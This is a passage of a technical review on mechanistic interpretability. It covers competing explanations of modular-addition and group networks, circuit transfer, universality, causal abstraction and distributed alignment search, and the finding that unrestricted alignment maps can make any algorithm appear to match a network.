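The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

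Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues could not distinguish them by their answers, but they could by the extra factor. In a network whose attention was fixed to be uniform, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b. When they isolated one circle at a time in this network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores and the clock formula for about 75%. In a standard transformer, the score depended much less on a − b. Between these designs, networks switched from pizza to clock as the researchers increased the influence of attention. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers used circles, and the rest arranged the numbers in lines and more complicated curves.

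McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the two algorithms are versions of one method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks do something similar but approximate. Each neuron responds to a set of answers that are close together on one of the circles, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap.

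In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed clock network, the inputs to the neurons formed the same disc of midpoints as in the pizza network. They also trained 703 networks across four designs, and the two kinds of transformer were almost indistinguishable. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

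This is good evidence about what reaches the neurons. But Zhong and colleagues had also measured how independent the correct answer's score is of a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. The networks are not identical, and whether they run the same algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm has to include. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. More networks can fit a template that broad, but knowing that a network fits it reveals less about what that network does.

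### Proofs that rank explanations

Researchers have given different explanations of the same kind of network trained on group multiplication. In a typical task, the network receives two of the 120 ways to shuffle five objects and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that its neurons sort shuffles into classes, such as all those that move a certain object to a certain place, and use the classes to rule out answers.

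In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues proposed that the neurons track how a shuffle rearranges a small fixed set of vectors, which accounts for both properties.

To compare explanations, they turned each one into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network. The program works in four steps:

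1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the correct answer wins in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

The real network must be right on all of these inputs. A false explanation cannot raise the result above the true accuracy, because step 3 allows for every deviation. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful here only if it gives a high guarantee with less computation.

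The explanation based on classes guaranteed 0% for all 100 networks. The new one guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, and its program took about a third of the time needed to test every pair. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. The researchers inspected these and found that many did depart from the explanation.

Interventions had not distinguished between the explanations. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the class-based explanation could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction as before. The proofs, by contrast, can fail to support a correct explanation. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero may only mean that the program made overly pessimistic assumptions. A high guarantee also does not show that an explanation is unique, since another might support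 an equally good proof.

### One task, different inputs

A language model might also use different mechanisms for different examples of one task. Makou and colleagues looked for this using a copying task. The model sees a series of unrelated words, then some others, then the start of the first series again, and must give the next word. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

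In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency shared only 36.6% of their combined connections on average, but circuits from repeated runs on words of similar frequency overlapped hardly any more, at 38.5%. Makou and colleagues then took the connections found for only one frequency band and added them to the core that all the circuits shared. On average, this improved performance on other bands 81–97% as much as on the band the connections came from. In every model except the smallest, connections that appeared in most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

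They conclude that the discovery method picks from a set of interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could find a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. The tests found the difference. However, the circuits don't distinguish between token positions, so the tests could miss a difference at that level.

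Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the form of the task as well as the words, for example by using three names instead of two in sentences like the mango one. They compared 136 pairs of variants in three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the prompt listed objects and the box that held each, and the model had to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit extracted from questions about the first object in the list recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions but 27% on questions about the eighth.

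The two results are compatible. All nine of Rai and colleagues' comparisons on copying tasks transferred both ways, which agrees with Makou and colleagues' finding. A failure to transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate, because Rai and colleagues kept only 5% of each model's connections and may have cut something that both variants use.

Their other experiment is more worrying for the usual method. They mixed addition problems with the box questions and extracted a single circuit from the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B. It recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box questions, which was as good as or better than the circuits extracted for each task alone. Yet the addition circuit was useless on the box questions, and the box circuit recovered only 12% of performance on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two separate ones. A researcher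 who believed the prompts all belonged to one task could not have told from the score that there were two mechanisms.

### One task, different models

Universality is the assumption that different models learn the same features and circuits. If it holds, researchers can study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which more of the internal detail matches. They find support for the weak form in attention patterns and circuits that recur across models and tasks.

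Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test for the weak form that does not require knowing the algorithm. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. To compare two models, they make variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's internal states are more similar to those of its own variant or the other model, after allowing for any linear transformation. If the model's own variant is always closer, the score is 0. If each is closer half the time, the score is 1.

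They first tried this on networks they had built by hand to detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms they used sorted the list, and two counted its members. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the task from the mango sentence, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the two families solve the task differently. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads may therefore be a poor guide to how a Pythia model completes the sentence, even though Pythia models of very different sizes seem to complete it in similar ways.

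The test depends on knowing which parts lie outside the circuit. If several circuits fit a model equally well, the choice between them affects which variants Sun and Toneva can make, so the test does not entirely avoid the identifiability problem.

Evidence for the strong form is weaker. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared transformers trained from different random starting points, up to the size of Pythia-70M. Their feature directions matched only after a rotation. The coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, so it seems fair to call these the same features, but a direction found in one model can't be used in another until the rotation is known. The match may be much worse between different architectures. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5% of features were transferable. The method could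 explain part of such a gap, because two dictionaries trained on the same model can also differ in most of their entries. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, argues that universality should be split into several questions, which can have different answers for the same pair of models.

### What to do when several explanations survive

One response is to add criteria until only one explanation is left. Simplicity is an obvious criterion, but Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one in their experiments. They also ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one more neuron. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. Wu and colleagues prove that a stricter standard can distinguish between explanations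 that earlier tests could not. But nothing guarantees that any set of criteria will leave exactly one. In classical mechanics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities and make identical predictions.

Another response is to ask only that an explanation predict what the model does and help people control it. For prediction on ordinary inputs, it makes no difference which of several equally accurate explanations is true. But it can matter for control, because someone who edits the network can produce combinations of values that no input produces. Some interpretations of the XOR circuit predict different outputs only for those combinations. An explanation tested only on ordinary inputs may therefore fail when people use it to control the model.

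Researchers can also accept a class of explanations and rely only on what they share. All 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit treat one neuron in the first hidden layer as "not both inputs are 1" and the other as "neither input is 1", though they disagree about which is which. Similarly, Makou and colleagues suggest extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This is the most reasonable response to the present evidence, because it keeps the well-supported part of an explanation without requiring a choice the data can't justify.

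Grouping explanations into classes requires a rule for deciding which ones belong together. Makou and colleagues mainly ask whether circuits work on one another's inputs, while Sun and Toneva compare internal states across variants of a model. The choice of rule matters for Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit, which works on both tasks. A rule based on performance alone could group it with either of the circuits it contains, even though those two do not work on each other's task.

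## Causal abstraction as a common framework

Researchers need a definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm before they can decide whether an explanation fits the network. The leading proposal is causal abstraction, which Davies and Khakzar put forward as a common framework for semantic and algorithmic explanation. A researcher writes the algorithm as a graph. The nodes are the semantic part of the explanation, and each is a variable that the network supposedly represents, such as whether two objects are the same. The arrows into a node show which other variables determine its value, and a rule specifies how. The arrows and rules are the algorithmic part. The network carries out the algorithm if changing a variable in the graph has the same effect as changing the matching state in the network.

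*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of the theory, in which both the algorithm and the network are causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one, usually from some of the others. In a network, the variables are the activations and the rules come from the weights. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, and everything that depends on that variable changes accordingly.

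### An equality task in a small network

Their main example is hierarchical equality, a task psychologists have used to study abstract reasoning in young children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The obvious algorithm has two inner variables:

Y₁ = (x₁ = x₂), Y₂ = (x₃ = x₄), answer = (Y₁ = Y₂)

In one example, the base input, whose run a researcher will change, is (A, A, B, C). Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the answer is false. Replacing Y₁ with its value from a source input, (D, E, F, F), makes it false because D and E differ, while Y₂ stays false. Y₁ and Y₂ are now equal, so the algorithm predicts true. Both inputs give false without the swap, so a swap that only carried over the source's answer would fail this test.

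Researchers call the same swap inside a network an interchange intervention. It is a form of patching in which they use the algorithm to predict the output beforehand. The following network, adapted from one that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) built in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, is small enough to check by hand. It receives the letters as numbers, from A = 1 to F = 6, and its first layer has four neurons:

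n₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), n₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

n₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), n₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first two letters match, n₁ and n₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is positive. With p = n₁ + n₂ and q = n₃ + n₄, the rest of the network computes

y = |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)

and answers true if y is 0 or less. The researcher runs the network on the source, records n₁ and n₂, and writes these values into the run on the base:

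| | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | false |
| Source (D, E, F, F) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | false |
| Base with n₁ and n₂ from the source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.98 | true |

The network answers true, as the algorithm predicts, so this swap counts as a match. Replacing n₁ alone would have left the answer false. Replacing n₂ alone would also have left it false if the source had been (E, D, F, F). Y₁ therefore corresponds to n₁ and n₂ together.

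### The definition in symbols

One match proves little. For the algorithm to be an abstraction of the network, every intervention in some specified set has to match. Write L for the network (the low-level model), H for the algorithm (the high-level model), and Lᵢ for the network under intervention i. Run(Lᵢ) is the list of values that all its variables end up with. The researcher needs two translations. The alignment map τ, also called an abstraction map, turns a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables, and ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if

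τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every i in the set. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. In the example, i sets n₁ to 0 and n₂ to 1, and ω(i) sets Y₁ to false. Both sides then give the inputs A, A, B, C, with Y₁ false, Y₂ false and the answer true.

The abstraction is constructive if τ works piece by piece. Each variable X of the algorithm has its own group of network variables, Π_X, which overlaps with no other group, and its own function π_X from the group's values to values of X. For Y₁, these are

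Π_Y₁ = {n₁, n₂}

π_Y₁(n₁, n₂) = true if n₁ = n₂, otherwise false

Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values. Here the second layer of neurons drops out, n₁ and n₂ become one variable, and every pair of unequal values becomes "false".

They also built a larger network by hand, for inputs made from three shapes, and a computer check found that every swap matched. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one for each inner variable.

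In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand what a group's values mean. The usual solution is to assign meanings using ordinary runs, so that the group's state on an input stands for the value of the algorithm's variable on that input. If two inputs put the group in the same state but give the variable different values, the proposed abstraction fails. Only states that some input produces get a meaning this way, although a swap can combine these states in ways that no input does.

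### Variables without neurons of their own

Training rarely gives each variable its own group of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that a search for such groups failed in a network that had learned hierarchical equality. The search succeeded when the activation space of a hidden layer was rotated first.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores Y₁ along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and Y₂ along (−0.8, 0.6), with +1 for true and −1 for false. On the base input above, Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the state is

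(0.6, 0.8) − (−0.8, 0.6) = (1.4, 0.2)

On the source, both values are reversed and the state is (−1.4, −0.2). Replacing only the first neuron's value gives (−1.4, 0.2). Its components are −0.68 along the first direction and 1.24 along the second, so the swap makes Y₁ false but also makes Y₂ true, and the answer stays false.

The swap works if the researcher first describes each state by its coordinates along the two directions. The base is then (1, −1) and the source is (−1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate gives (−1, −1), which is (0.2, −1.4) in neuron coordinates. The state now encodes both variables as false, and the later layers' answer becomes true.

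Distributed abstraction adds this change of coordinates to the definition. Let T be an invertible function on the network's activations, and let T(L) be the same network in the new coordinates. H is a distributed abstraction of L if H is a constructive abstraction of T(L). Because T is invertible, the new description loses no information. Researchers can also treat the new coordinates as separate parts, which means that they can set two of them in either order with the same result, and that setting one again replaces the earlier value. In practice T is almost always a rotation, a choice that relies on the linear representation hypothesis.

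### Distributed alignment search

In a real layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, nobody can guess the right rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it as follows:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, such as Y₁, a place in the network, such as one layer at one token position, and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Start with some orthogonal matrix R. Multiplying a state h by R rotates it (and may reflect it) without changing any lengths or angles. The first k coordinates of Rh are the current guess at where the network stores Y₁.
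3. Draw a base and a source, and work out the answer y* that the algorithm gives after the swap.
4. Run the network on both inputs. Rotate the two states, swap the first k coordinates, and rotate back.
5. Continue the base run from the new state, and adjust R so that the network becomes more likely to answer y*.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with many pairs, then test the final R on pairs that played no part in training.

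If P is the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new state in step 4 is

h′ = Rᵀ(P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base)

The usual training loss is the cross-entropy,

loss(R) = average over pairs of −log p(y* | h′)

where p is the probability the network gives to y* when it continues from h′. Only R changes during training, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. A variant called boundless DAS also learns how many dimensions to swap.

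The score in step 6 is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer / swaps tested

If every input serves as its own source, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

### What a score of 90% means

Suppose DAS finds a subspace for Y₁ that scores 90% on new pairs. A researcher can conclude that, on inputs like the ones tested, changing this subspace usually affects the answer the way changing Y₁ should. This is much stronger evidence than a probe with 90% accuracy, which shows only that the information is present.

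The score should be compared with a baseline, though. If Y₁ is true for half of all inputs, half of all random swaps leave its value unchanged. In an accurate network, a subspace with no influence on the answer would pass all of those swaps and score 50%. A score of 90% could therefore mean that the answer changed in only 80% of the cases where it should have.

It also matters whether the failures are scattered at random or occur because the explanation is wrong about one kind of input. If the model handled 5% of inputs differently from the rest and every swap between the two kinds failed, the score would still be 90.5%.

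IIA also doesn't measure how strongly the network favours its answer. When Wang and colleagues changed only which name the S-inhibition heads marked as repeated, the average margin in favour of the original name fell by half but stayed positive. IIA would probably count most of these swaps as matches for the algorithm that tracks the order of the names.

A high score doesn't rule out other algorithms, and a trained rotation may succeed through pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large models as aiming in practice for approximate causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues define this as scoring above a cut-off on a measure such as IIA, but they leave the choice of cut-off to the researcher.

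### Setting a concept directly

An interchange intervention can give Y₁ only a state that the network has produced on another input. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, reformulated the method so that researchers set a property to a chosen value. A researcher would alter the base's own state until it represented "the first pair differs", instead of copying a state from (D, E, F, F). This allows combinations of properties that no available input has, which helps predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

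They measure how well a model M matches a causal graph G with a score they call competence:

C = average over x and z of S(M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)))

Here x is an input, do(z) means setting the properties to the values z, and S measures the similarity of two outputs from 0 to 1. The graph describes which properties should matter for the task, so a high score means the model relies on the right ones.

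To set a property, they train a non-linear probe for it and shift the activation slightly until the probe outputs the desired value. The method doesn't depend on linear encoding, but it has the weaknesses of probes, and the shift may damage other properties. Davies and colleagues point out that some combinations of values may also have no corresponding meaningful model state.

BERT and RoBERTa, models with 110 and 125 million parameters, were tested on 14 relations between words. One task was to fill the gap in "A laser is a … which creates coherent light" with "device", which requires the relation "is a". Disturbing the model's representation of the relevant relation should change its predictions, and disturbing the other 13 should not. BERT scored 0.38 on average and RoBERTa 0.33, compared with 0.07 for a model whose predictions change every time.

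That baseline makes the scores look better than they are. By the same formula, a model whose predictions never changed would score 13/14, or 0.93, because it would be right about all the irrelevant relations. The low scores therefore suggest that many predictions changed when they shouldn't have, either because the models rely on irrelevant relations or because the interventions damaged more than their targets. The graph for each task also has only one arrow, from the relevant relation to the output, so the experiment tested which concepts affect the answer but didn't test a procedure with several steps.

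### Applications to language models

In 2024 Davies and Khakzar found that every application of causal abstraction up to then was limited either to a small, simplified model and task or to interventions in only one layer of a larger model. They concluded that nobody had yet used the framework to show how a real model transforms its representations from layer to layer, which is what an algorithmic explanation requires.

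Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, have since applied it to three language models. They look for the inputs on which an explanation holds, rather than relying on one overall IIA. They keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, and link two of them if swaps in both directions give the predicted answers. Then they search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

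| Task | Model | Overall result | Where the explanation holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a logical formula | GPT-2 small, fine-tuned for the task | IIA about 78% | Within each of two buckets, which differ in one part of the formula |
| Say who did what in a list of ten groups | Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 24% of input pairs linked | Mostly the first three groups and the last |
| Name the language of a city | Llama-3.1-8B | IIA 14.3%, about 10% of pairs linked | Among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, with IIA around 98% |

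The formula in the first task was (P and Q) or R, where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. GPT-2 small learned to evaluate it with 99.7% accuracy. It could have done so in more than one way, since (P or R) and (Q or R) always gives the same result. Li and colleagues began with an algorithm that had no inner variables, only the answer. DAS found a near-perfect match at the end of the text and a partial one, with an IIA of 78%, at an earlier token in layer 7. The second match was partial because this part of the network stored R, which was always the same as the answer in one bucket, where "P and Q" was always false.

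A calculation supports their reading. Each comparison was true half the time, so "P and Q" was true for a quarter of inputs. If the swap carries over only R, it gives the wrong result when R is false in the source and "P and Q" differs between source and base. For random pairs, this happens with probability 1/2 × 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or about 19%, so the expected IIA is about 81%, close to the score they found. An intermediate score can therefore come from a state that perfectly represents a variable other than the hypothesized one.

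They then added "P and Q" as a variable and repeated the procedure. They found a state for P in layer 5 and one for "P and Q" in layer 7, and concluded that the model computes (P and Q) or R rather than the equivalent formula. This analysis covers more than one layer, but the model was small and they had trained it on an artificial task.

In the second task, Gemma had to answer a question about one of a series of statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer". The hypothesis, from earlier work by Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues, was that the model first finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the answer from there. Swapping the whole state at the last token in layer 15 supported this for statements near the ends of the list but not for those in the middle. Bucketing recovered the same division without anyone inspecting each position. When a classifier based on sparse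 autoencoder features selected new inputs for the well-explained bucket, swaps among them had an IIA of 98%. A classifier that used only position achieved 90%, so the inputs that fit the hypothesis differ from those that don't in more than position.

The city result is much weaker than its 98% score suggests. If English is spoken in both cities, swapping the language variable between them should change nothing, so a swap that does nothing would still pass. The logic task's other bucket has the same problem, because "P and Q" was always true there and the answer never varied. A bucket is informative only if it contains swaps that ought to change the answer. The Gemma bucket does, because it covers several positions. In Llama, swaps between languages mostly failed, although the researchers had trained the subspace to isolate language from a city's other attributes. They conclude that the subspace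 separates a few large language groups but doesn't represent language in general.

These experiments partly overcome the limitation that Davies and Khakzar described. They include pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters, but each experiment on the two larger models tests only one variable in one place. Li and colleagues say that most of their hypotheses involve a single variable and that errors may build up when several interact. The method also needs a person to supply a task and a first hypothesis, so it improves explanations more than it discovers them.

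### Whether a match amounts to an explanation

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is enough, almost anything carries out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard defend distributed abstraction as a better answer because it requires the causes and effects in the system to match those in the algorithm.

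Their account also connects the two kinds of explanation. They hold that an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. In the equality algorithm, Y₂ satisfies all three conditions. It depends on whether the last two objects match, it helps to determine the answer, and setting it to false when they match makes the answer wrong. The neurons n₃ and n₄ then represent the same property as Y₂ because they play the same role in the network as it does in the algorithm. On this view, a researcher can't determine what a state means without some account of the procedure it belongs to. If several algorithms fit the network, its states may have several defensible meanings.

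The condition about error can conflict with choosing the algorithm that best fits the network. Suppose a trained network treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly, but under that algorithm the network has made no mistake. To say that the network misrepresented the pair, a researcher has to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, which fits less well. The better explanation may therefore have an IIA slightly below 100%.

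A harder case is a circuit that computes D₁ = (x₁ = x₂) but never uses it, and works out the final answer, D₂, directly from all four objects. Y₂ is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree, so an invertible change of variables turns this circuit into the two-step algorithm, even though nothing in the circuit seems to hold Y₂. To set Y₁ to false, a researcher has to set D₁ to false and rewrite the rule for D₂ so that it is true exactly when x₃ and x₄ differ. The output is then exactly what the algorithm would produce, but the researcher has supplied part of the computation herself.

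Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this circuit implements the algorithm, since people can use the algorithm to work out how to control the circuit. They accept the same conclusion in general, even though nearly every network would implement nearly every algorithm for its task if the change of variables were unrestricted. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. A child who uses the two-step algorithm to solve the equality task with shapes and faces should also manage it with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task. One task was to say whether a price lies between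 two numbers, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira.

This defence is reasonable, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a weak claim, and most of what readers want from that claim depends on a separate test with new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect that test to succeed only if the variables are native to the way the system works. They suggest that linear maps may partly ensure this, but they don't name a class of maps that always would. They think the right class may differ between brains and networks, and from task to task.

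## Why a successful match can be empty

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that causal abstraction rules out almost nothing unless researchers restrict the alignment map. They then showed that a computer can learn empty matches in practice.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The theorem says that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

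1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one after another. All possible texts qualify.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same state.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer, meaning that some state of the layer leads to it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
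5. The network solves the task.

The result covers swaps that use values some input can produce, which are the swaps researchers normally run. Its assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail if the final matrix prevents some token from ever getting the highest score, but this seems rare in practice.

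The hierarchical equality task shows how the proof works. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a layer stores Y₁, whether the first two objects match. She can construct a map as follows:

1. Give every input its own code number. Different inputs produce different states, so each code belongs to one state.
2. Choose new coordinates in which any single coordinate reveals the code. If (A, A, B, C) has code 17 and (D, E, F, F) has code 42, their states might become (17, 17) and (42, 42). The first coordinate is assigned to Y₁ and the second is the spare.
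3. Swap the first coordinate, which gives (42, 17). No input produces this combination, so the researcher can still choose which activations it stands for.
4. Look up the algorithm's answer. Code 42 makes Y₁ false and code 17 makes Y₂ false, so the answer should be true.
5. Let (42, 17) stand for some unused activations from which the network answers true. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are always enough for every combination to get its own.

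If she does this for every pair of inputs, and layer by layer for algorithms with several steps, every swap succeeds even if the network doesn't represent Y₁. The map computes the answer, and the rest of the network only has to output it.

### Matches with untrained networks

The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map from a limited number of examples. To test this, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and the researchers looked for a group of neurons to match each variable. A linear map is the kind distributed alignment search (DAS) normally learns. The non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, which the researchers trained in the same way and could make larger or smaller.

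They first tried these on hierarchical equality, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons that was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the algorithm with Y₁ and Y₂ fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher might conclude that the network had finished using the two variables by then. With non-linear maps, the score was close to perfect in every layer, which removed the evidence for that conclusion. The most complex maps even scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

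The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and works out the answer from there. It scored about 50% with every kind of map. The states still contained the necessary information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same one. A non-linear map could score over 99% on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. The maps were probably too small to memorise what the theorem requires, so a learned map is less powerful than the one in the theorem.

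The researchers then tested the algorithm that tracks the order of the names, using the task from the mango sentence, on four Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four. The alignment was perfect for untrained versions of every model and somewhat worse for the fully trained 31M and 70M models.

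An untrained model violates the theorem's fifth assumption but can still have a high IIA. IIA measures only the model's output after a swap, and a swap between two different inputs creates a combination that the map can send to a hidden state that produces the output the algorithm predicts.

The 410M model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training, including before the first step. Linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. These patterns mostly held in five other versions of the model, trained from different random starts. One never learned the task, and in another even the non-linear map failed, perhaps because the researchers hadn't tuned its training.

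The most worrying experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. If P, Q and R are yes-or-no comparisons, then (P and Q) or (Q and R) always equals Q and (P or R), but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first formula's intermediate values in its second layer, and another to hold the second formula's. With linear maps in that layer, the correct formula scored perfectly and the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both formulas scored nearly perfectly in both networks.

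### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores in another form, such as the concentric shells found in recurrent networks, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for.

The dilemma arose in ordinary networks that had learned the P, Q and R task without a built-in formula. In the later layers, linear maps matched the first formula increasingly well early in training and then less well, while non-linear maps continued to match it almost perfectly. These scores are compatible with two explanations. The networks may have moved the variables into a non-linear code that the linear maps missed, or they may have stopped using the formula, and the non-linear maps supplied it themselves.

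Researchers had already had this argument about probes. If a layer loses no information about the input, a powerful enough probe can read any property of the input from it. Researchers proposed using control tasks, reporting accuracy and complexity together, measuring how concisely the probe describes the labels, or looking for a property without using labels, but the field never agreed on a solution. Interventions test whether the network uses the information, which seemed to avoid the problem, but a flexible map can make the network appear to use information that it doesn't.

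Penalising complex maps is sensible, and the 410M model offers some support for it. The eight-layer map worked at every stage of training, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Researchers can therefore learn something about the model from how simple a map can be. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies another layer. If one algorithm scores 90% with a linear map and another scores 98% with a two-layer map, which one a researcher accepts depends on the penalty she chose.

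A better reply is that the theorem guarantees nothing about new inputs. Its map is in effect an enormous lookup table, with no entries for new sentences. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410M model. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

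This test exposes the emptiest matches, but it may not identify the right algorithm in a trained network. In the experiment with the known formulas, the wrong formula scored nearly 100% on new examples made of random numbers. The scores above 80% on random networks also came from new examples. New inputs probably have to differ from the training inputs in some systematic way, as new names do, and it isn't always obvious what that difference should be.

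A third reply is that a transformer's architecture justifies linear maps. Saurez and colleagues' theorem partly supports this, but it covers only features that a linear interface can recover, and MLPs can use others. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear maps because the maps' scores followed the 410M model's accuracy, though they admit they can't justify this preference formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may do part of the task. Their success with the known formulas is less impressive because the researchers had trained the variables into separate groups of neurons, where even an identity map could find them.

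Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features. That seems right, but it gives researchers no method for choosing a map when they have no such reason.

### Swaps that use a dormant pathway

Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a very small network that copies a number x. Its three neurons and its output are

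n₁ = x, n₂ = 0, n₃ = x

output = 2n₂ + n₃

Only n₃ carries the number to the output. n₁ has no effect on the output, and n₂ would affect it but is always 0. If the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, their states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The source lies 2.83 further than the base along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), so a swap along this direction adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The new state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5.

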